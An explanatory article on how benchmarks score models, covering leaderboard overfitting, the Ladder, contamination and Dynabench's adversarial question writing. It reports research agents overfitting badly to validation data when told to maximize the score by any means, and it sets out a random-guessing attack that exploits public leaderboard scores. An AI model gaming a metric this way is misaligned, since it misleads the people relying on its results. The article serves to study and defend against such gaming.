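# Dynamic benchmarking: how Dynabench and later platforms score submitted models, and how this differs from static leaderboards

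## What a benchmark is and what it means to submit a model

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. It consists of a set of questions, whose answers the organizer knows, and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models that different teams built in different ways. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call a dataset and scoring rule a benchmark only after a research community has adopted them as its common basis for comparison.

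Most benchmarks are static, meaning that their questions stay the same, and a public leaderboard ranks models by their scores. A dynamic benchmark is designed so that its questions, scoring rules or opponents change over time. Examples include Dynabench, where people write new questions meant to make a current model fail; sites that rank chatbots by users' votes; and contests in forecasting future events. Organizers build dynamic benchmarks because static ones stop being useful, sometimes within little more than a year. However, scores from different dates on a dynamic benchmark may not measure the same thing.

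### From answers to a score

Developers train a model on data that, for many language tasks, consists of examples with their correct answers. The organizer then scores the finished model on a test set, which is a separate collection of questions. The test set has to be separate because a program that had only stored the training examples would answer them perfectly and fail on anything new. Many datasets also have a third portion, the development set, which teams use to tune their systems before the test.

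The scoring rule is called the metric. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Suppose a test set holds ten sentences from film reviews, and people have marked each one as positive or negative. A model that labels eight correctly has an accuracy of 80%. That score may be less impressive than it looks, because if seven of the ten sentences are positive, a program that always answers "positive" scores 70%.

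Leaderboards often combine several such numbers into one. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) collected nine English tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether two sentences mean the same. On pairs of news sentences, its best baseline model scored 78.0 for accuracy and 84.4 for F1, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The model's score for that task was the mean of the two, 81.2. Its overall score was the mean of all nine task scores, equally weighted, which was 70.0. The 65.1 included for a small test of pronouns was the score for always giving the more common answer, used because no model had beaten it.

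### Four things a team can hand in

"Submitting a model" can mean reporting a score, uploading a file of predictions, handing over the model, or giving access to it through an API. The organizer can check different things in each case.

A self-reported score is a number in a paper or product announcement that the organizer cannot check from the number alone. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, warns that such scores often rest on different data and different prompts. Even an honest score can mislead. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. The summary of ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the same model 62.7%. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and controls what it can remember from one step to the next. ARC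 Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize also got 99.9% when it ran the model with OpenAI's harness. The score was therefore reproducible, but it could not be fairly compared with scores from the standard harness.

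The research group Epoch AI had a similar problem with FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard mathematics. Epoch's results for OpenAI's o3 models differed from OpenAI's own. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing time, or a different subset of the problems (180, where Epoch used 290). Epoch had no part in OpenAI's runs and could not tell which of these explained the difference.

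To enter GLUE, a team ran its system on the test questions, on its own machines, and uploaded a file of predictions, which the website scored. Every entry answers the same questions under the same metric, so the organizer can be sure the scores are computed correctly and consistently, but cannot see how a team produced its answers. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the successor to GLUE, forbade teams to use the unlabeled test questions in developing a system, or to pass information from one test question to another. An uploaded file may not reveal a breach of either rule, so both depend largely on trust. A file also covers only the test it was made for. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that when an organizer adds new test data, older models drop out of the comparison because nobody has run them on it.

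Handing over the model itself removes much of this doubt. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, a team that seeks verification submits its program as a notebook on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. Staff read the code to check that it does not record the hidden tasks or send them to unknown services. Then they swap in those tasks and run the program, which has 12 hours to finish. An organizer who holds a working model can also measure its speed and memory use, and can run it again on tests created after the team submitted it. This arrangement, called evaluation as a service, does not reveal what the model trained on, so ARC Prize looks for indirect signs of problems with the training data. On ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the results on public and hidden tasks are within three percentage points of each other.

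Companies that sell access to a model seldom hand over the model itself. Instead, the organizer sends each question to the company's servers through a programming interface (API) and gets an answer back. The organizer controls the questions, the prompt and the scoring, but has to trust the company about which model is answering. Technical failures can also affect the score. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on 48 problems in July 2025, eight ran into network errors or timeouts, and Epoch's rules generally counted such problems as wrong.

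When an organizer tests a model through a commercial API, the company running the API receives the questions. ARC Prize requires such companies to agree not to retain its tasks, but acknowledges that some may still leak over time. It calls the tasks it uses this way "semi-private". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 semi-private tasks for ARC-AGI-2 and another 120, never exposed to a commercial API, for the final scoring of its competition.

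### What can change

In a dynamic benchmark, the questions are the most obvious thing that changes. An organizer can write new ones every month, or ask people to write questions meant to fool whichever model is currently strongest. The metrics can change too, such as when an organizer measures speed as well as accuracy or lets each reader choose the weights. On platforms that score models in head-to-head contests, the opponents also change.

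The list of ranked models also changes, as it does on static leaderboards. Adding a model to GLUE did not change the test or the scores of earlier models. In head-to-head contests, a new model is also an opponent, so adding it can change the scores of existing models.

Some benchmarks fall between static and dynamic. ARC Prize issues a new version of ARC-AGI roughly once a year and keeps the tasks fixed within each version, which Wohnig and colleagues class as partly dynamic. Correcting mistakes in a test set is different because it changes the questions as a repair, not as part of the design.

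### Why fixed tests wear out

Saturation is the point at which the top models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. GLUE reached it quickly. In 2018 its organizers wrote that solving it was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". By early July 2019 the best entry had an average score of 88.4, above the 87.1 they had estimated for people without special training. Models still had plenty to learn, but the average no longer showed it. They beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks, and on GLUE's separate diagnostic questions, which test things like negation and logic, they scored 0.42 on a correlation scale where people scored 0.80. SuperGLUE was released that year with its best baseline model nearly 20 points behind people, and Wohnig and colleagues count it among the benchmarks that saturated soon after release.

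FrontierMath Tier 4 is the current example. Epoch built it from 50 research-level problems, mostly written by professors and postdoctoral researchers, each with an answer that a computer can check. A model gets one point for a right answer and zero otherwise. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), recounts that the best score at the July 2025 launch was about 5% and that Epoch suggested some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Later that month, Epoch's own run of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, led the table in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, where the top score is 100.

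The first and last scores in that climb come from slightly different tests. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven more in June 2026. Epoch had earlier raised tenfold the amount of text a model may read and write per problem. Faulty problems lower scores because a model can answer correctly and still lose the point, but they cannot account for much of the rise. All the models tested by launch had together solved three problems, which would be only about 10% of the 31 that needed no repair.

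Epoch has since moved to harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gives models 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four systems scored zero.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Wohnig and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, correctly guessed hidden answer options in 57% of cases on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, well above chance. Private questions reduce the risk but do not always eliminate it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, which raises the suspicion that its models had an advantage. Anthropic does not have that access, yet its Claude Fable 5 reached 90.2% on Tier 4, so seeing the problems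 beforehand is a poor explanation for the saturation as a whole.

Annotation shortcuts are patterns that people accidentally leave in questions when writing or labelling them, and that give the answer away. In one common task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People who have to write a contradiction often use the word "not", so a model can learn to look for that word and ignore the meaning. GLUE checked for such shortcuts by training two simple programs on the second sentences alone and testing them on its diagnostic questions. The programs got 32.7% and 36.4% right, close to the one in three expected from guessing, so the second sentences alone did not give the answers away. An early release of another GLUE task did contain a shortcut and was replaced. Models can also find shortcuts in mathematics. Jay Pantone,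 who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical tricks, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. On a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone, a team gains nothing by making its model smaller or faster, though many users would prefer that. Developers can publish only their favorable results. They can also submit repeatedly, keeping whatever changes raise the score, until the system fits the test set better than it fits the task (adaptive overfitting). To guard against these problems, ARC Prize uses an unusual rule. It accepts commercial models on its verified leaderboard only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that customers won't keep paying for a model that is good only at the test. This is a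 crude filter, and smaller teams must instead seek verification with open-source code.

Leaderboards differ in what produces the score and in how many attempts a team gets. The score may come from a file checked against hidden answers, a model running on the organizer's computers, the votes of strangers or the outcome of an election. GLUE allowed two submissions a day, and SuperGLUE allowed two a day and six a month. Such limits cap how often a team can get a score, but stopping a team from entering many different models at once takes a separate entry limit.

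## Hidden test sets and repeated submissions

Hiding a test's answers does not prevent adaptive overfitting, because each score reveals a little about which predictions were right. Contest platforms guard against this by holding back part of the test until the end and limiting the number of submissions.

### The public and private parts of a test

In a typical contest on Kaggle, contestants download training examples with answers and test questions without them, then submit predictions for the whole test. Kaggle randomly divides the test questions into a public part and a private part, without telling contestants which questions are in which part. The server scores every submission on both parts but shows only the public score during the contest (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). When the contest closes, Kaggle reveals the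 private scores, which decide the winners. The two parts can differ in size. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyzed a photo-quality contest with 3,600 questions in the public part and 8,400 in the private part.

Contestants usually get private scores for only some of their submissions. Before the deadline, each contestant chooses a few for the final ranking, usually two, according to a guide to Kaggle from the publisher Packt. Zindi, another contest platform, had a similar rule in a contest on financial health that ended in March 2026. One contestant, okonp07, objected in *A Case for Evaluating All Submissions Against Private Data* (2026) that the public ranking was a poor guide to the private one, so contestants had little basis for choosing their best two.

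Scoring every submission on the private part of the test set and keeping the best result would reward teams for submitting more models. Suppose a team has 100 equally good models, each right 80% of the time, and the private part has 1,000 questions. If the models make their mistakes independently, the highest score among the 100 will be about 83%, compared with about 80.7% if the team submits only two.

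### Limits on submissions and accounts

Submission limits vary from contest to contest. CrunchDAO, which hosts prediction contests, allows five submissions a day under its *Resources Limit* rules, and more in some contests. Zindi changed the limits partway through a contest on identifying fish ponds. In June 2026 a contestant pointed out that the site allowed five submissions a day and 100 in total, although the contest overview listed ten and 300 (jonanakai, 2026, *Submission Limits*). A Zindi employee replied that the organizers had revised the limits the week before.

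Overfitting is only one reason for these limits. In kirusha's thread *Increase submissions limit* on the platform DrivenData, a contestant asked for more submissions and was told that organizers set the number before a contest starts, taking into account computing time, dataset size and the risk of overfitting to the test.

A limit on each account does little if one team can use several accounts. According to a summary of Kaggle's team rules by the education company Aralia, larger teams do not get more submissions per day, and two teams can merge only if their combined submissions fit within the limit. A skin-imaging contest hosted by the ISIC Archive lets each team enter up to three approaches, ranks each one separately, and tells teams not to submit from several accounts. The organizers of a contest on the medical-imaging platform Grand Challenge admit they cannot stop team members from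 submitting separately, so if a team submits more than two models, they count only its two worst.

### How scores leak the answers

Suppose the public part of a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 lists of random answers. Each list should get about 500 right, but luck typically moves the score by about 16 either way. If a list gets 490 right, the contestant knows without another submission that reversing every answer would get 510 right. After the contestant reverses every list that scored below half, the 100 lists average about 51.3% correct.

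For the final submission, the contestant answers each question the way most of the lists do. A list that is right 51.3% of the time is barely better than a coin toss, but the vote combines 100 of these small advantages. On a given public question, about 51 of the 100 lists are right, give or take five, so the majority is right about 60% of the time, which gives a public score of about 60%. The contestant still scores 50% on the private questions, because the public scores contained no information about those answers.

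Blum and Hardt analyzed a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. They proved that with *k* submissions and *n* questions, the gain over guessing grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). In the example above, 400 submissions would raise the public score to about 69%. With 100 submissions and 10,000 questions, it would be only about 53%. Rounding does not help much, because the attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within about 1/√*n*. For 4,000 questions that is 1.6 percentage points, far coarser than the five decimal places Kaggle reported.

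Submission limits slow the attack. A hundred submissions take 50 days under GLUE's daily limit and almost 17 months under SuperGLUE's monthly limit. A contestant with 20 accounts and five submissions a day on each could make all hundred in one day, so platforms also need rules about accounts.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that gives contestants less feedback, which they called the Ladder. It uses error rates, so lower scores are better, and the organizer chooses a step size in advance. It works like this:

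1. The team starts with no score.
2. For each submission, the organizer computes the error rate on the public questions and keeps it hidden.
3. If the error rate is below the team's displayed score by more than the step, the leaderboard displays the new error rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. A team's first submission always gets a score.
4. Otherwise the leaderboard displays the old score again.

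Suppose the step is one percentage point and a team's displayed error rate is 20%. If its next submission has an error rate of 19.4%, the team sees 20% again and cannot tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse. If the following submission has an error rate of 18.7%, the team sees 19%. Small improvements change the displayed rate only once they add up to more than a step.

This blocks most of the random-guessing attack. An ordinary leaderboard gives a useful score for every random list, but the Ladder does so only when a list beats the best so far. Each success makes the next one less likely, so only about log *k* out of *k* random lists succeed. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 public questions, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's score was off by no more than they would expect from the luckiest of *k* random lists.

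They also proved a guarantee that holds however contestants choose their submissions. It concerns the gap between the displayed score and the lowest true error rate among the submissions so far, where the true error rate is the one a model would have on unlimited new data. With a suitable step size, this gap is very likely to be at most a constant times

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

The number of submissions appears in this bound only inside a logarithm. With 4,000 questions, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises the bound by about 13%, whereas √(*k*/*n*) grows 32-fold. The bound grows slowly because a one-point step allows only about 100 improvements, and between improvements the team learns only that it has not improved. This leaves few enough possible histories of feedback that the organizer can rule out a badly misleading score in nearly all of them at once.

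The guarantee is weak for contests of realistic size. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's full inequality gives a margin of more than 20 percentage points at 95% confidence. The inequality is more useful for showing how error grows with submissions than for judging how far to trust a particular score. They also showed that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log *k*/*n*) for *k* submissions and *n* questions. This limit is lower than the error their method guarantees, and Hardt (2017) narrowed the gap in *Climbing a shaky ladder* by adding randomness to the method. Halving the error takes about eight times as many questions with the original version and between five and six times as many with the randomized one.

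Choosing the step is awkward in practice, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically. It compares a new submission with the team's previous best, question by question, and shows a new score only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference. They reran the photo-quality contest with this version on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams. The rankings hardly changed, and only a few entries in the top ten changed places. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, while the evidence that it stops cheating comes from the simulation.

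The Ladder keeps a separate best score for each team, so it also relies on each team using only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant has. Blum and Hardt suggest a more cautious version that avoids this problem by keeping one threshold for each leaderboard rank instead of one for each team.

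### How much overfitting happened on Kaggle

Researchers can measure adaptive overfitting directly on Kaggle because of its format. The public and private questions usually come from a random split of the same data, so a model that has not adapted to the public part should score about the same on both. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

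The closest analysis covered the 34 contests that used accuracy as the metric, and averaged the difference between public and private accuracy over all submissions to each contest. Most of the averages were within two percentage points of zero, and they fell about evenly on both sides, as they would by chance. Five contests had larger gaps, but all five had other problems. One had not split its questions properly at random, three had very small test sets, and one had about 4,000 test examples that came from only seven people.

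An average over all submissions could hide overfitting by the leaders, who have the most reason to tune to the public score. Roelofs and colleagues therefore looked separately at the top 10% of submissions. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions, this group's public scores were about one point too high. In the largest contest, with 35,247 submissions, they found little sign of such a gap. Statistical tests still showed more differences than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so there was probably some mild overfitting. They suggest using a test set of at least 10,000 examples.

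One point can still matter a great deal to a contestant. In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, which had almost 2,000 participants, the top ten were close together. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and that it finished eighth in the final ranking.

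Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, studied a wider range of contests and found an average gap of about 5–10% between public and private scores. This is not comparable with the one-point figure above, because they divided each gap by the range between the best and worst public scores, so a single very bad submission can make all the gaps in a contest look small. They also counted gaps in both directions, so chance differences raise the average.

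Some of the largest drops had more to do with a change in the data. In the M5 contest, contestants forecast Walmart's sales, and the private score covered a later period than the public one. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by about 1.02 to 1.05. This improved their public scores and seemed sensible because sales had risen in June in previous years, but that pattern did not hold in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell a long way, and some that had not used a multiplier rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. Using the multiplier was partly tuning to the leaderboard, but it would have done less damage if the private score had covered the same weeks as the public one.

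### A new test for ImageNet

Most Kaggle contests end after a limited time, but ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had been a central benchmark for image recognition for almost ten years by 2019. That year, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took 10,000 images from the same photo site as the originals, uploaded at around the same time, and paid workers to check them under the original instructions. They built a 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, in the same way, and then ran models from the previous decade on both.

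Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues found that newer models lost less than older ones. If years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had more rounds of tuning behind them. On ImageNet, AlexNet, the early model that began the rise of neural networks on that benchmark, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed.

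The drop probably occurred because the new images were slightly harder. For each image, Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object named in its label, then used these shares to build three versions of the new test. Models scored about two points higher than on the original test when the new version contained the images workers agreed on most, but about 12 points lower on the version meant to match the original most closely. All the images had correct labels, so a seemingly minor choice about which ones to include changed scores by about 14 points.

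The experiment could not rule out that years of reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. In that case, newer models would not have lost more than older ones, and the inflation could not have been separated from the effect of the harder images. The Kaggle results make this less likely, at least for contests, because the two parts of each contest's test were equally hard.

### Why the worst case seldom happened

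The random-guessing attack requires a contestant who is trying to exploit the scores. Most contestants are trying to build good models, which restricts what they submit. They train on the same data, often with the same software, and their models tend to make the same mistakes. Luck therefore inflates the best score much less among a thousand similar models than among a thousand random lists. Researchers may also follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, if they keep a change only when it clearly beats their previous best. Recht and colleagues considered both explanations and found little evidence to favor one over the other.

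The number of possible answers matters too. Learning that a yes/no answer is wrong reveals the right one, but learning that one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories is wrong leaves 999 possibilities. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that having more categories lowers the maximum gain from any attack. The gain from the attack they constructed is inversely proportional to the number of categories.

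More recently, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested the idea that good strategies in machine learning are simple enough to describe in a few words. Such a short description cannot include the quirks of hundreds of test questions. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus developed models on eight datasets, using its scores on a validation set to decide what to try next. Another agent then compressed each strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from only the note and the training data. It largely succeeded, which should not have been possible if the first agent's success had depended on peculiarities of the validation set.

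They also tried a stricter Ladder, which showed agents only whether a submission had beaten their best so far. The agents did at least as well as they had with full scores. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and seven improvements, this version's guarantee is between 2.4 and 4.7 percentage points, which is small enough to be useful.

The same agents overfit badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Those gains disappeared when another agent tried to reproduce them from a short note. Research agents can run far more experiments than people, so human contestants' good record on overfitting may not carry over to agents that have a strong incentive and access to the answers.

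Automatic tuning without language models also gives mixed results. Tuning programs try many settings and keep the one with the best validation score, but that setting sometimes does worse on new data than one they tried earlier. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found this in about 40% of runs. It was more common when programs optimized accuracy than when they optimized a finer-grained measure that accounts for the model's confidence.

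Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable. Their data cannot settle this, because the contests they studied already had submission limits and private scores. Contestants knew that a high public score would not win the prize, so they had less reason to try for one.

### Why language models changed the problem

Kaggle contestants learn about hidden answers only from their scores. But language models train on huge amounts of web text, which may include test data. This contamination can give them an advantage on the first submission that submission limits can't remove.

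Many leaderboards make contamination easy. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, reviewed 24 leaderboards for generative models. Of the 15 that score models on a benchmark instead of by votes, ten publish their test data, and eight of those ten also accept models from outside developers. Some leaderboards let developers report their own scores. One is MTEB, which ranks models that turn text into numbers for uses such as search.

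It is easier to show that contamination exists than to measure how much it raises scores. Suri and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that language models have seen millions of test examples in training. This measures exposure, and a model may see a question once among trillions of words without remembering it. The MMLU audit of GPT-4 is evidence that the model remembered particular questions, but it does not establish what the model would have scored otherwise. Measuring that requires new questions of the same difficulty, which the ImageNet experiment shows are hard to make. Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks, as ARC Prize does, is easier but depends on the two sets being equally hard.

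Private questions bring back the older problem of repeated scoring. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and it acknowledged the risk of overfitting. That many scores would be enough to work out every answer to 100 yes/no questions. ARC's puzzles are much better protected because each answer is a whole grid of colored squares, which a random guess will almost never match. Even so, with thousands of entries competing on 100 tasks, the winning score is probably partly due to luck.

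One remedy is to publish the attempts as well as the best result. Readers can discount a team's top score if they know it tried 50 versions, but not if it tested them privately, as companies have done on the voting site Arena. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) make much of this work visible in *TabArena*, a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data. For most models, they ran the default settings and 200 randomly chosen alternatives. They picked the best settings by cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside part of the training data as a practice test, so the real test data played no part in the choice. They also released their code, results and predictions, so other people can count the attempts and repeat the selection. However, TabArena's datasets are public, so a developer could still train on the test rows. A benchmark can prevent this by using questions that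 did not exist when the developer built the model.

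## Dynabench: writing new test questions against current models

Dynabench, a website that Facebook (now Meta) opened in September 2020, collects new test questions from people who see a current model's answers as they write. It encourages them to find questions the model gets wrong. This model is called the "model in the loop". If it relies on a shortcut, such as treating the word "not" as a sign of contradiction, writers can keep exploiting that shortcut until someone fixes it.

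### Adversarial NLI

Dynabench grew out of Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. In an example from Meta AI (2020), "Socrates is a man, and men are mortal" entails "Socrates is mortal", contradicts "Socrates is immortal", and is neutral about "Socrates is a philosopher", which could be true or false.

For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write sentences that a model would label wrongly. The first model was BERT, a Google language model that the researchers had trained on two older NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI. After each round, they added the new examples to the training data and trained a stronger model for workers to try to fool in the next round.

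| Round | Model in the loop | Its training data | Source of passages | Examples | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One BERT model | SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 18,946 | 18.33% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | SNLI, MNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and round 1 | Wikipedia | 47,460 | 8.07% |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models | The same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides | 102,859 | 8.60% |

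RoBERTa is Facebook's improved version of BERT. In rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of it from different random starting points and picked one at random to answer each attempt. A writer therefore gained little by learning the quirks of a single copy.

Fooling the model became harder after round 1. The rate of confirmed errors fell by more than half, and the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Part of that rise came from a rule change that let writers make up to ten attempts in later rounds, compared with five in round 1. The error rate rose slightly in round 3, when the passages became more varied, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell again, to 6.92%.

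Round 2 also introduced a better type of model, so these figures do not show how much the new training data helped. A better measure is RoBERTa's accuracy on the round 2 test, which rose from 19.3% before it trained on any round 2 examples to 44.3% afterward.

### From a passage to a test question

Dynabench turned this procedure into a public platform. One of ANLI's round 2 examples shows how it works:

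1. **Context.** The writer receives a passage explaining that people use melee weapons in hand-to-hand combat, whereas ranged weapons act at a distance.
2. **Target label.** The writer has to produce a sentence that the passage contradicts. To make the task easier to grasp, the instructions describe this label as "definitely incorrect".
3. **Attempt.** The writer enters "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."
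4. **Live answer.** The model gives a probability for each label. Its top choice is entailment, so it appears to have failed. If it had chosen contradiction, the writer would have tried again with the same passage.
5. **Reason.** The writer explains the answer: these weapons are good for fighting hand to hand, but not at range.
6. **Validation.** Other people label the pair. One chooses contradiction and another chooses neutral, so a third breaks the tie in favor of contradiction. If the validators had not backed the writer, the example would normally have been thrown out.
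7. **Use.** The example joins ANLI's development set. Confirmed errors can go into the training, development or test data. Attempts that the model labelled correctly go only into the training data, and nobody checks them.

Nie and colleagues also reserved some writers' questions for the test set, so that a model could not benefit from having learned those writers' habits. Models trained on all of ANLI scored three to five points lower on these questions than on the full test set, a difference Nie and colleagues considered negligible.

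Dynabench also showed which words most influenced the model's answer. Volunteers could write examples alongside paid workers, and a leaderboard ranked people by how well they fooled models. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) explains that a new round could begin once new models handled most or all of the examples that had fooled earlier ones. By the time the platform moved to MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, it had over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 examples.

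### The four initial tasks

Dynabench opened with four tasks in English. The NLI task took over ANLI's three rounds and started a fourth, which had two different types of model in the loop. The other three tasks each used their own version of the procedure.

In question answering, the writer reads a Wikipedia passage, asks a question about it and marks the words that answer it. The model then selects its own answer from the passage. If the two answers share too few words, the platform counts the model as fooled.

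The sentiment task asks whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. One of Meta AI's examples is a restaurant review that calls the tacos "to die for" and complains that it "stinks" not to be able to return soon. The review is favorable, but a model might label it negative because of the unpleasant words. In *DynaSent*, Potts, Geiger and colleagues (2020) first used a model to search existing Yelp reviews for difficult sentences, such as ones it labelled positive in one-star reviews. They then trained a better model partly on the results and put it on Dynabench, where people wrote sentences to try to fool it. Five people labelled each sentence, and it received a final label only if at least three agreed.

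Some of the sentiment writers started from scratch, while others edited a sentence from a real review. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) report that editing produced more varied language. They offer this as a partial answer to the objection that people trying to fool a model write unnatural sentences. They agree the risk is real, and recommend combining examples written to fool a model with ordinary text in both training and testing.

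Hate speech is difficult to judge, so the organizers hired and trained analysts to write statements that the model would wrongly classify as hateful or harmless. For about half the entries after round 1, the analysts also made a small edit that reversed the correct label. After four rounds, the model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, which suggests that it had learned to handle more than these analysts' entries.

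### The validated model error rate

Dynabench's main statistic is the validated model error rate (vMER). It is the number of model errors that other people have confirmed, divided by the total number of examples written.

Suppose writers produce 200 examples and the model disagrees with the writer's label on 60 of them. Validators side with the writer on 45 and reject the other 15, so the vMER is 45/200, or 22.5%. Without validation the rate would have been 30%, because the writers' 15 mistakes would have counted as model errors. In ANLI, validation cut the rate by about half, from 18.54% to 9.52%.

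In 2021, Kiela and colleagues published these figures for the first four tasks:

| Task | vMER | Examples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43.90% | 41,255 | 4 |
| Sentiment | 35.00% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Question answering | 33.74% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Natural language inference | 33.24% | 170,294 | 4 |

Kiela and colleagues warn that the rates in the table may not be comparable, because the tasks used different interfaces and models. The tasks also had different standards for confirming an error and different writers, and trained analysts may be better than crowdworkers at finding a model's weaknesses. The table therefore does not show that hate speech was the hardest task for models. The way a platform counts attempts can also change the rate. A writer who fools a model on the fourth try produces a rate of 25% if the platform records all four attempts, but 100% if the writer experiments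 elsewhere and enters only the successful one.

The NLI figure of 33.24% is also too high to be the overall rate of confirmed errors. ANLI's three rounds contain 169,265 examples, which would be nearly all of the 170,294 in the table, and their combined rate of confirmed errors was 9.52%. Even if the model had failed on all of the thousand or so remaining examples, the overall rate would be only about 10%. The 33.24% must come from a different calculation, which Kiela and colleagues do not explain.

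Kiela and colleagues took the high rates as clear evidence that language processing was "far from solved". People could find many errors when they looked for them, but the rates don't measure how often the same models failed in everyday use, where few users are trying to cause a mistake. Kiela and colleagues emphasized these errors deliberately, arguing that a model's worst behavior matters more than its average behavior if people are going to rely on it in critical systems.

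### Scoring a model that arrives later

A vMER applies only to the model that people were trying to fool when they wrote the questions. A model built later has no vMER because nobody has tried to fool it yet, but its builders can run it on the test questions from earlier rounds and get an ordinary score, such as accuracy. Meta AI's *DynaBench* page invites model builders to upload their predictions for this purpose. For them, this is much like entering GLUE, except that the set of questions grows with each round.

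A new model has an advantage over the model that the question writers were trying to fool. ANLI's test questions all fooled the model of the time, so BERT's score on the round 1 test is zero by design. The RoBERTa models scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds. They scored above zero because a question that fooled one copy of the model did not always fool the others. Potts and colleagues instead built their test sets so that the best available model would score no better than chance. In both cases, the test design fixed or nearly fixed the old model's score in advance, so a new model that beats it may not be better overall.

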